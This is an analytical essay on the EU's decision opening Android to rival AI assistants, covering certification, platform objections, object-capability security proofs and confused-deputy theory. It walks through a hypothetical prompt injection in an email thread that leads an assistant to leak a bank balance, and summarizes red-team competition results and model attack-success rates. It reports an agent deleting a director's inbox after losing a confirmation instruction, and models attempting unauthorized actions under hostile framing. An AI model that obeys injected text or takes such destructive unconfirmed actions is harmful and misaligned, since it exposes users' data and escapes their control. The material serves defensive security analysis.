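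Applications may also have less say over screen automation. The Commission says that both the application and the user choose which stored data and structured actions to make available, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. Even if Bank's developers offered assistants no functions, an assistant could still open Bank in a virtual window and press its buttons. In an object-capability design, Bank, or the system on its behalf, would need to be able to refuse.

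### Certification, suspension and consent

The decision treats five features as restricted: central access to applications' data, context-aware intelligence, structured on-device integration, screen automation and system integration. For these, Google may require an assistant to meet objective, non-discriminatory privacy, security and integrity standards, but it may not add other commercial requirements.

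An assistant that meets the conditions becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Two of the criteria, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, are that the assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what the user wants, and that it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The developer may also have to show that it tracks new AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for assessing the assistant's resilience. Services that aren't AI assistants can apply through a separate process.

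Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks. Independent certifiers, as well as Google, will be able to assess assistants.

Google can also temporarily suspend a qualified assistant's access to the restricted features if Google has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer criticises this power because the measures don't say how strong the evidence must be and because Google would be judging a competitor. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals.

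According to the commentary, letting Google assess its rivals before they can use the features that matter most to an assistant contradicts an earlier decision about interoperability with Apple's iOS. In that decision, the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't choose which outside companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that no one can independently verify a gatekeeper's lack of trust in them. The most likely explanation, according to Wolters Kluwer, is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

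Certified assistants still need the user's consent. The Commission says users decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. Google can't add unnecessary friction or cumbersome settings for rivals, and the consent conditions for ambient data must be the same for rivals as for Google's own services.

This limits how Google could introduce a powerbox. If ChatGPT had to open a thread picker for every email while Gemini searched the mailbox freely, the two wouldn't have equally effective access. Google could more easily defend a picker that Gemini also had to use, but it isn't clear whether the Commission would accept a change that made every assistant less convenient.

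### Apple's objections

Apple has no direct stake in how Android works, but it expects the Commission's reading of Article 6(7) to affect iOS. On 13 May 2026 it sent the Commission a response to the April draft, arguing that the draft departed from least privilege, which is close to Miller's principle of least authority. The draft would have opened screen contents, notifications, contacts and text messages to any application for any use, and a simple game could have asked for continuous microphone access.

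Apple also warned that if an application were compromised, its sandbox would no longer contain it. If one application can operate others by imitating the user, neither the user nor the operating system can easily tell its commands from real taps. Apple also objected that developers put data in AppSearch because Google controls who can read it, and that they might stop if that control disappeared, which would leave all assistants with less data.

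These are good arguments for narrow references but weaker ones for treating a platform's own assistant differently. Least privilege applies to every program, whoever made it. Apple justifies an exception by saying that a platform's owner has an incentive to look after its users, while an outside developer may not. That is a reason to trust the company, but it doesn't make the company's model less likely to follow instructions hidden in an email. Apple's two examples of AI systems that leaked data or were vulnerable to leaking it were Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Vertex AI, both from companies that make operating systems.

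Apple's criticism of consent screens has better support. Apple cites a survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents. Nobody granted appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent falsely declared that it needed some data, 78.2% of users agreed to share it. The draft would have let developers describe their data use in their own words and ask for consent inside their applications. It would also have discouraged Google from repeating prompts.

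Apple adds that one person's consent exposes other people's data. For example, Dana's messages are in the user's mailbox, but Dana never sees the consent prompt. Apple compares relying on the user's consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

The survey tested yes-or-no prompts about types of data, the kind that Roesner and colleagues designed their permission buttons to replace. It doesn't show that people would choose badly from a list of email threads. Such a picker wouldn't protect Dana, whose messages go to the assistant either way, but it would stop the same tap from exposing messages from everyone else who has written to the user.

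Apple's own alternative is a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would handle sensitive requests on behalf of outside assistants.

The July decision met some of these objections by introducing certification. Apple had wanted applications vetted before they got access to high-risk features, and had objected to a draft rule that only neutral outside bodies could vet them. Google can now vet applications for the five restricted features. Ambient data isn't one of them, so Apple's complaint about microphone and screen access still applies to the final text.

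### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* stated that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely and that phone makers play a key part in vetting them. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, responded in more detail in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. Twelve outside security specialists signed the post. Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome certification but name three loopholes.

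The first claim is that Google must make ambient data available to any application without certification. The Commission's list supports this, though an application would still need the user's consent. This seems to be the decision's weakest point for security. A live microphone or screen stream is among the hardest kinds of access to narrow with references, and the decision does not include it among the kinds for which Google can assess the receiving application.

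Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that users must be able to bypass certification and give any application restricted features, such as screen automation. They expect scammers to talk people through the steps. The Commission doesn't mention a bypass in its explanation. If the bypass works as they describe, certification mainly protects people who never try to get around it, and someone pressured by a caller pretending to be their bank may well try.

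Their remaining complaint is that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. This is less alarming as Wolters Kluwer reads the measures. Google would lose its monopoly on approval, but it would approve the certifiers and could revoke certifications or suspend an assistant that is causing harm.

The News International reported in September 2026, in *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals*, that Google had challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. Such a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension.

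### The case for openness

Most people carry one phone, so, as Scott Morton points out, an assistant has to reach them through an operating system that either Google or Apple controls. If only that company's assistant can see the screen and act in applications, it can win without being better. This is the argument for opening Android. The Commission says 60% of EU users have an Android device.

Scott Morton sees AI assistants repeating what happened in search. Google paid phone makers, browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. Authorities in the EU and the United States then spent more than a decade trying to undo the result, largely without success. AI assistants may also improve as more people use them, so a temporary advantage could quickly become permanent. Scott Morton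 concludes that it is better to act before one company dominates.

This history also explains why the Commission is wary of warnings and extra prompts. Scott Morton writes that platforms have defeated earlier remedies by attaching burdensome permissions to the alternatives. Apple presents evidence that people agree to almost anything, while Scott Morton worries that repeated warnings put people off a competitor's product. The same prompt can produce both reactions, because neither depends on what the assistant will read.

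Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* argues that the two companies use security to justify keeping their platforms closed. They have an obvious commercial interest in their objections, but their more specific claims can be checked, and the one about ambient data is sound.

Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, expresses doubt that major assistants will use the new features. To comply with the DMA, Apple built an elaborate system for outside browser engines, but no company has released such an engine for iOS because the EU alone is too small a market to justify the work. An assistant's supplier might have more to gain than a browser maker, but it would also have to maintain a separate version for Android in the EU.

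The post also claims that Google isn't allowed to apply any checks to outside assistants, but this overlooks certification. It reads the rules for applications as requiring an application such as Slack to share its data with every assistant or none, so Slack couldn't share its data with Gemini alone. If that is right, Mail's developers couldn't refuse a particular assistant they distrusted. They could still protect their users by offering only narrow functions to every assistant.

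Article 6(7) requires only that rivals get the same access as Google's own services, so the case for openness doesn't depend on broad access. Google could in principle comply by giving Gemini less. Daring Fireball discusses a drastic version, in which Google reduces Gemini to an ordinary application in the EU, but leaves open whether the decision allows it. A milder change, at least for structured actions, would be to limit all assistants, including Gemini, to references for single threads and events. This would address much of Apple's objection about least privilege and still let assistants compete on equal terms. However, Google would have to redesign features it already sells, and proactive suggestions would suffer most.

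### Judging the assistant and limiting it

Certification protects the user by having a certifier examine an assistant and its developer and decide whether they are good enough to have access. A capability limits what any assistant holding it can do, so the limits of Dana's reply facet hold whether the assistant is well made, badly made or under an attacker's control.

That kind of limit is also easier to check. Wolters Kluwer says the Commission could test a permission's scope or a programming interface, but has no comparable test for whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". The certifier has to predict how a learned component will behave in untested situations. Suppliers also update their models often, so an assessment of one version may not hold for the next.

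In an incident described in Apple's response, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026. The director had told it to wait for confirmation, but it lost that instruction and carried on. A certifier might or might not have noticed this weakness beforehand, but an agent with references only for reading one thread and replying to it could not have deleted the inbox.

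Certification can cover what references don't, such as how the supplier stores the data its assistant has read and whether it uses that data for advertising. It also matters more for the central data store and screen automation, where even the narrowest practical grant is wide. A certified assistant with access to the store can still read most of it, so a mistake by the certifier could expose far more than Dana's thread.

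## What can be proved about a component whose behaviour is unknown

Unlike certification, reasoning about references doesn't require predicting how an assistant will behave. An engineer can assume the assistant will do whatever causes the most harm, then work out what it still can't do with the references it holds. Researchers have proved limits of this kind for several programming languages and processor designs. The proofs cover any program that could run in those languages or on those processors, whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

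### Permission and authority

Miller illustrates the difference between permission (what a program may do directly) and authority (everything it can bring about) with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts. Bob doesn't, but Bob can send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. If Alice's programmer made it reject Bob's requests, Bob would lose this authority even though neither program's permissions had changed.

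Miller later helped turn these ideas into formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which bases them on a small object-oriented language. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) illustrates them with a short program. Object `b` holds a reference to object `a` and, when called, increases a number stored in `a`. Object `d` holds a reference only to `b`, but it can change the number by calling `b`, so it has authority over `a` without permission. Object `c` has permission without authority, because it holds a reference to `a` but its code never uses it.

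We know `c` is harmless only because we can read its code. An assistant might hold a reference to Bank and never use it during months of testing, but this wouldn't prove the assistant harmless, because its behaviour depends on text it hasn't read yet.

The Dana request also shows how authority differs from permission. Dana has no permissions on the user's phone, but the assistant reads what Dana writes and can reply from the user's account. If the assistant does what Dana's text asks, Dana has authority to send email as the user, just as Bob has authority over the accounts file. A review that listed only permissions would miss Dana's authority.

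### Bounding authority on a graph of references

Nobody can calculate exactly what authority a program will have, because that depends on what every program involved will do. Miller instead looks for a larger set that is certain to contain the program's authority. The assistant can't cause a payment from Bank if such a payment lies outside this set, but may or may not be able to if it lies inside.

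Let A be the assistant, and let K be the set of components whose code we know and rely on. Miller's notation then gives three sets:

- EA(A), the eventual authority, is everything A will really be able to cause.
- BA(A), the behaviour-based bound, is everything A could cause if the components in K ran their known code and everything else, including A, did anything its references allowed.
- TA(A), the topology-only bound, is the same set when K is empty, so that we assume every component is hostile.

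The rule is EA(A) ⊆ BA(A) ⊆ TA(A), where ⊆ means that each set lies inside the next. Adding a component to K can shrink the bound but never enlarge it.

The topology-only bound is the easiest to calculate because it needs only a map of the references, showing which objects have any connection to the assistant. A theorem by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman shows that some rules for changing permissions make such calculations impossible. Miller points out that it does not show they are impossible in general, as many people have read it.

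For the phone, though, this bound is almost useless, because the powerbox can reach Mail, Calendar and Bank and can also send references to the assistant. If we assume the powerbox is hostile too, it might give the assistant a reference to Bank. The bound becomes useful once K contains the powerbox, the three facets and their caretakers.

| Bound | What an engineer has to know | What it allows after the Dana grant |
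|---|---|---|
| TA | Which component holds which references | Nearly everything on the phone |
| BA | Also the code of the powerbox, facets and caretakers | Reading the thread and Thursday's busy times; sending one reply, with any text, to the fixed recipients |
| EA | Also how the assistant will respond to everything it reads | Perhaps only a sensible reply, but nobody can calculate this |

The facets and caretakers that limit the assistant are a few dozen lines of code, so a person can check them, although nobody can check the assistant in the same way. Miller and Shapiro regard using checked code to limit unchecked code as the normal way to build security on capabilities. The analysis behind the claim that capabilities can't be revoked ignored this limiting code, in effect treating it as hostile, like the code it limits.

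### How a proof can cover unknown code

Some properties of a program can be proved without seeing its code. The argument is easiest to follow for a processor with capabilities, where the program can act only by executing instructions from a fixed list. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) states that, on a small processor of this kind, arbitrary code that starts with only safe values can't exceed the authority of those values.

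*Cerisier* (2026) outlines the method of proof. Suppose an untrusted program starts with only values that are safe to share. The proof shows, for each kind of instruction the program might execute first, that the program still has only safe values afterwards. The same argument then applies to every later instruction. If the program calls trusted code, that code needs a separate argument. *Cerisier* extends the method to enclaves, which are protected areas of memory whose contents the processor can certify to another party.

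Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly proved a similar result for programming languages in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010). They studied web pages that combine applications from companies that don't trust each other. In their model, every effect is a read or write of a memory location, and one application can influence another if it can write something the other can read. An application's authority is an upper limit on its reads and writes. If no application has authority to write anything a later one has authority to read, and none has authority over a forbidden resource, then none will influence a later one or touch a forbidden resource, whatever its code does.

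The theorem requires a language with two properties. A component can't affect the authority of anything it has no connection to, and it can't give another component more authority than it has itself, except over newly created resources. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every language meeting their definition of capability safety has both properties. Real systems often lacked them. In Facebook's restricted version of JavaScript, two applications could exchange messages by attaching text to a built-in function that both could reach. The researchers used a related flaw to break out of Facebook's sandbox.

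Maffeis and colleagues assume that the programming language is deterministic and that applications run one after another. Language models usually generate text partly at random, but fixing the random choices in advance makes a model a deterministic program, and the theorem covers every such program. The second assumption is more restrictive, because applications on a phone run at the same time.

The theorem also concerns components that should be isolated from each other. It could help separate an assistant's Mail instance from its Bank instance, but it is of little use for a single instance that is supposed to use Mail and Calendar together.

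### Proofs about facets and caretakers

Facets need a stronger kind of proof than the topology-only bound, as *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) showed. One of its examples is a ticket dispenser with a hidden counter that starts at zero. Each call returns the current number and adds two, so an attacker who can only call the dispenser should never be able to make the counter odd or negative. The topology-only bound cannot establish this, because the dispenser holds a reference to the counter and the bound therefore treats access to one as access to the other. It would likewise treat a facet that returns only Thursday's busy times as access to the entire calendar.

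Devriese and colleagues considered a language with an extra operation that lists all the references inside an object, to show that this was a real gap and not just a difficulty in the proof. The language still obeys the rules about how references spread, but an attacker can use the operation to get a reference to the counter and set it to any value.

Their own theorem accounts for the behaviour of the code behind each reference. An engineer chooses a limit on effects, such as "prints only capital letters". If everything the unknown code starts with respects the limit, whatever the code does also respects it. The limit may depend on what has already happened, as in "produces at most one output". The reply facet for Dana's thread, which works only once, enforces such a limit.

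The theorem also shows that control over references can't force unknown code to return a particular value, stop it from combining two actions that are acceptable separately, or stop it from using the references it has. So the Dana grant can't make the assistant offer a true time or keep it from copying a sentence from the thread into its reply. The unknown code may also never finish. Devriese and colleagues proved all this for a simplified core of JavaScript, without exceptions or prototypes.

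Some earlier proofs dealt with each example separately. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, gave reusable, computer-checked proofs for whole patterns, including the caretaker and the membrane. The proofs rely on "low" values, from which no program can extract a direct reference to private data. Verified code that hands out only low values keeps its internal guarantees even when it runs alongside arbitrary hostile code.

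A read-only wrapper, for example, is low only if everything it returns is low. This is the formal reason Mail's thread reader returns plain text instead of live message objects.

Unlike Maffeis and colleagues, Swasey and colleagues allow several parts of a program to run at once. The user could therefore revoke access after the caretaker has checked it but before the protected operation runs. To prevent this, their caretaker holds a lock during the check and the operation, so a revocation waits for any current call to finish. The theorem assumes that the hostile code contains no memory addresses at the start, though it can obtain them while it runs. It guarantees that the trusted code's own checks never fail, but the program as a whole may still get stuck.

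### Trusted code that calls unknown code

Sometimes the trusted code has to call the unknown code. Mail, for example, would have to call the assistant if the assistant had asked to be notified when Dana answered. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to specify what must stay true during such a call. In the paper's example, a shop asks a buyer to pay and passes the buyer a reference to the shop's account. Anyone with this reference can pay money in, but withdrawing money also requires the account's key. The shop has no information about the buyer's code, which could call back into the shop or do anything else its references allow.

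Drossopoulou and colleagues prove that the call can't reduce the shop's balance if the buyer can't reach the key beforehand and the shop's code never leaks it. The guarantee holds until the call returns. It can't hold forever, because the shop's owner must be able to withdraw money later.

They also describe a faulty version in which anyone can replace the account's key. The method for withdrawing money is the same in both versions and is safe by itself, but an attacker can set a new key and then use it to empty the account. Mail's developers could make the same mistake by adding to the facet an operation that changes a reply's recipients. The send operation would look as safe as before, but the assistant could now write to anyone. A reviewer therefore has to check all of a facet's operations together.

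This method assumes that only one thing happens at a time, that references are unforgeable, and that outside code can enter the module only through its public methods. The programming language or the underlying platform can guarantee the last of these, but on a phone the kernel would have to do it. A complete proof for the Dana request would have to combine proofs about the kernel, the powerbox and the facets, and none of these works does that for a phone.

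An agent harness built at Amazon has come closer to proving properties of the code it runs. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, which is written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each authority the agent has received, and every file or network operation requires such a token. Text that the model reads can therefore change which operations it attempts without changing which ones it is allowed to perform. The proofs show, for instance, that an agent can't give itself new authority or start another agent with more authority than its own.

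Eisenach and colleagues list what each result depends on. The build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but there is no proof of this. The theorem that an agent stays inside its folders covers only the text of a file path, so the harness has to check separately for links that lead outside them.

### What changes when the unknown component is a learned model

None of these proofs requires a specification of the untrusted component. The object-capability model was built for code that might be faulty, hostile or unavailable for inspection, and this includes language models. The lack of a specification therefore doesn't weaken BA(A), as long as the language model is not in K.

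Recent designs for AI agents follow this principle. *AGENTCAP* lets the model choose actions but treats each choice as an untrusted request, and the system must separately establish that the request is authorized. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same rule to coding agents. The model reads the user's request together with files that anyone might have written, so the harness ignores any claim of authority in the model's output and instead checks a record stored outside the conversation.

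A learned model rules out any tighter bound that relies on the model to attenuate, select or refuse. In an ordinary system, an engineer might give a small program access to the whole mailbox and prove that it only passes on one thread. The program could then go in K. If an assistant holds the mailbox and is supposed to pass one thread to another agent, there is no such proof, so the other agent's bound has to include the whole mailbox. Similarly, if an assistant can open every thread but is supposed to select only Dana's, the tightest provable bound on its authority still includes every thread.

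Refusal matters most for prompt injection. The bound has to include the possibility that the assistant obeys any text it reads, so anyone who can put text in front of it may gain its authority, as Dana did earlier. Tests may show that a model nearly always ignores injected instructions, but this is only evidence that the worst case is rare and doesn't remove it from the bound.

Ordinary programs have bugs too, so K never contains only code that we fully understand, and each component in it is a risk. But a few dozen lines of facet code are short enough to read and prove correct, and they stay the same until a developer changes them. Nobody has a comparable specification to prove a language model against.

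In L3M, when an agent proposes an action that the harness can't undo and that no token restricts, another model with no tools reviews it. Eisenach and colleagues prove that under the default settings an agent can't skip this review. They can't prove that the reviewer will decide correctly, because the reviewer is also a learned component.

### Counting sources and outlets

Counting pairs of sources and outlets shows how much the choice of references changes the bound. A source is anything an assistant can read, and an outlet is anything through which it can affect the outside world. Within one instance, every source forms a pair with every outlet, because information from the source might leave through the outlet, and text in the source might influence how the assistant uses the outlet. An instance with s sources and o outlets therefore has s × o pairs, and the total for separate instances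 is the sum of their pairs.

Suppose a standing assistant can read Mail, Calendar and Bank. It can also send emails, invite guests to events and make payments.

| Arrangement | Pairs | Can it answer Dana? |
|---|---|---|
| One standing assistant for all three applications | 3 × 3 = 9 | Yes |
| One instance for each application | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | No |
| One instance with the three narrow grants | 2 × 1 = 2 | Yes |

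The nine pairs include reading the bank balance and emailing it, which is the attack from the stranger's message. They also include reading an email and making a payment because of it.

If each application has its own instance and the instances can't communicate, both attacks are impossible. But the Mail instance has no information about Thursday, so it can't answer Dana. If the Calendar instance could send it the free times, the request would work, but Calendar and outgoing email would then form a fourth pair. If every instance could send messages to every other, all nine pairs would return.

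Of the three narrow grants, two are sources (Dana's thread and Thursday's busy times) and one is an outlet (the reply). Both source-outlet pairs are necessary, because the user wants a reply that responds to the thread and uses the calendar.

They are also much narrower than the pairs in the other arrangements. The reply has fixed recipients. The busy times contain no text, so a stranger who sends a calendar invitation can't use them to deliver a written instruction. At most, the stranger might make the user appear busy.

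This count is a rough measure, because it gives a bank balance the same weight as a free hour. It also leaves out the supplier's server. If the model runs there, the server receives whatever the assistant reads.

### Whether the bound is too loose to be useful

People want an assistant because it can combine applications, and every combination adds pairs. On this view, the bound either forbids what makes the assistant useful or allows too much to offer any protection.

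The Dana request is an exception. The assistant combines two applications, yet it can't read any other email, see the title of an appointment or access Bank. It needs a particular combination for each request, so the number of source-outlet pairs depends on the request, not on how many applications the phone has. A standing assistant with full access to ten applications, each with one source and one outlet, would have 100 pairs, while the narrow grants for Dana would still have two.

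The objection is partly right within those two pairs. For example, the bound allows a reply that lists every busy hour on Thursday. It limits who can receive the reply and what private information the reply can contain, but it does not ensure that the reply is any good.

The objection is more convincing when the assistant has to search for what is relevant, as with the flight number in the European Commission's example. The bound then has to include everything the assistant can search.

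An assistant that can read widely can still be limited in what it can do. If it can only show a flight number on the screen and must leave the user to send it, an instruction hidden in an old email can't make it send a message or a payment. The provable bound on what it reads is loose, but the bound on what it does on the phone is tight. If the assistant could also write to anyone without asking, both bounds would be loose.

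Eisenach and colleagues adopt a stricter design rule, under which no process may both read private data and send it. A process that follows this rule has no pair of a private source and an outside outlet. It also can't answer Dana by itself, because it would have to read the thread and send the reply. Another component would have to send the reply, and the protection would then depend on what that component accepted from the first.

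An assistant that works all day can also accumulate pairs. Suppose the assistant answers Dana, and the user then asks it to pay a bill, giving it one reference for reading the bill and another for paying a fixed payee. If a fresh instance handled the payment, it would add one pair to the earlier two, making three. If the same instance continued with Dana's thread and the busy times still in its context, there would be five, because both could also influence the payment.

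## When text the model reads decides which reference it uses

A proof about references establishes what an assistant can never do. Within that limit, the model chooses which reference to use and what to send through it, based on how it interprets text that outsiders have partly written. Object capabilities do solve a simpler version of this problem, which programmers met in the 1970s.

### Hardy's compiler

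Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX.

1. Anyone who ran the compiler could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's programmers made the compiler record usage statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it a licence to write any file in that directory.
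3. The same directory contained BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A user who had learned this name told the compiler to put the debugging output in BILL.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed it, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using.

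Hardy describes several repairs that don't work. The compiler can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. If it refuses only BILL, the other sensitive files stay exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

When programs access files through references, the compiler starts with one for STAT, and the user passes it another for the output file instead of a file name. The user has no reference to BILL and so can't pass one. Each reference both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so the operating system never has to work out on whose behalf the compiler is writing.

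In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started, capability researcher Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as a program that uses its own permissions on a resource designated by someone else. Karp adds that least privilege solves a different problem. If the compiler had been allowed to write only the two files it needed, STAT and BILL, the user could still have tricked it into overwriting BILL.

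### Why the solution lapses inside a model

References protect the compiler only if it keeps each authority tied to the purpose it was given for, a requirement Miller and colleagues set for any deputy. The compiler's code does this because the line that writes statistics always uses the reference to STAT, and nothing in a user's source file can change that line.

A language model has no such line. It picks an operation by writing the operation's name, and any part of its context, including Dana's email, can affect which name it writes.

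In his mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* (2026), Karp asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out confused deputies. William Leslie replied that it is easy to build one by having the deputy put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose. An assistant comes close to this when an email influences which references it picks by name. Endo's table of pet names stops a model from using `bank` when the table has no such entry, but if the user added `bank` for an earlier task, a sentence in Dana's email might lead the model to use it.

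Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved that capabilities can't prevent all confused deputy attacks, even in a very small programming language. They count a program as safe if, for every protected location, either the attacker can't affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities stop an attacker from passing the deputy a reference the attacker shouldn't have, as in Hardy's story, but not from influencing how the deputy uses a reference it already holds. In one of the paper's examples, the deputy copies a value the attacker controls into a protected location. In another, the attacker's input decides which of two values the deputy writes.

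Rajani and colleagues could prove that capabilities alone give complete protection only for the case where the deputy holds no reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't write directly, a restriction they call extremely strong. An assistant violates it because its job is to hold references that Dana doesn't have and use them after reading what Dana wrote.

Some influence is also legitimate. In Hardy's setting, a user who submits a longer program should get a larger bill, so the user properly affects BILL. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer exempt such code from the test by marking it as endorsed. Dana's email should also affect the reply, because a reply that ignored it would be useless. The difficulty is letting Dana's text shape the reply without letting it control anything else.

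### A hostile sentence in Dana's thread

Suppose somebody takes over Dana's account and sends another message asking about Thursday. Below the question, they include a fake older message in which the user agrees that the assistant will send the current bank balance to an accountant at a certain address.

Under the broad grant, if the model mistakes the forged message for the user's words, it requests the balance from Bank and uses Mail to send it to the address in the message. The phone permits both operations. The assistant then answers the question about Thursday, and the user may notice nothing.

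With the three narrow references, the model may be just as likely to treat the forged message as genuine, but the attacker can influence only the text of one reply to the thread's fixed recipients.

| What the hostile text asks for | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| The bank balance | Possible | Impossible |
| A copy of another email thread | Possible | Impossible |
| An invitation that adds a stranger to an event | Possible | Impossible |
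| Every busy hour on Thursday | Possible | Possible, in the reply |
| A statement that the user accepts a price or will pay a deposit | Possible | Possible, in the reply |

The outcome in the last row could seriously harm the user, because the attacker would have a message from the user's real address agreeing to something the user has never considered.

Narrow references can also be unsafe when one instance holds several of them. If the user says, "Answer Dana and my landlord," one instance may hold two threads and two reply facets. Hostile text in Dana's thread could then lead the model to include the landlord's complaint about late rent in the reply to Dana, even though each reference is as narrow as it can be.

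### What agent frameworks check

Even if a model chooses badly, the harness could still refuse the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits to see whether they do this. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to a payment service. All three limit which operations the model can request, but by default none reliably checks whether the values in a request are allowed.

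One demonstration used a simulated payment system and, in place of a manipulated model's output, a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried out the change.

The "capability gates" in the paper's title are lists of available operations, which are much weaker than object capabilities. If an agent may change the payout account and the model fills in the account number, the name comes from the model but the authority comes from the harness. The same separation caused the trouble at Tymshare. A facet with a fixed payee would remove it.

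Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that compares each request with rules an operator wrote in advance. It refused the attacker's account because the account wasn't on the operator's list. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests. An earlier version had accepted "not a number" as a payment amount, so even a small checker needs careful testing.

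The rules must come from a source that no model output can influence, or an injected instruction could change them too. A shop can list its payout accounts in advance, but a phone's user can't anticipate every email and payment, so a general assistant would need rules written for each request.

Mellafe Zuvic also summarizes tests of how often 27 models attempt an unauthorized action when hostile text presents it as necessary for the user's task. The average rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, though rates varied widely within each group. This framing was often far more effective than a crude instruction, raising the rate from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral-large and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, so they don't measure how often real attacks cause harm. Even so, the supplier of a high-volume assistant has a financial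 reason to choose a cheaper model, which may increase the risk.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, a security firm, ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all cases, leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user.

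About 3% of attack attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The harmful actions were close to the agent's real task. In one scenario, the user asks for any urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing message makes the agent mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Permission to manage the inbox covers that action. Read-only access would stop the agent from marking the notice as read, but the summary would still omit the deadline.

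Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Reasoning mode might also have made the models more resistant, but most ran without it. However, participants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges.

Participants kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady rate as they made more attempts, even against the stronger models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

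Developers now publish similar measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two Decoder articles on Anthropic's results, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, show a large improvement over time. VentureBeat gives figures for the February 2026 model Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August update.

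| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
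| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies. Even for one model, the result depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a screen.

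An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded fairly easily in others. An average rate may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in a particular application.

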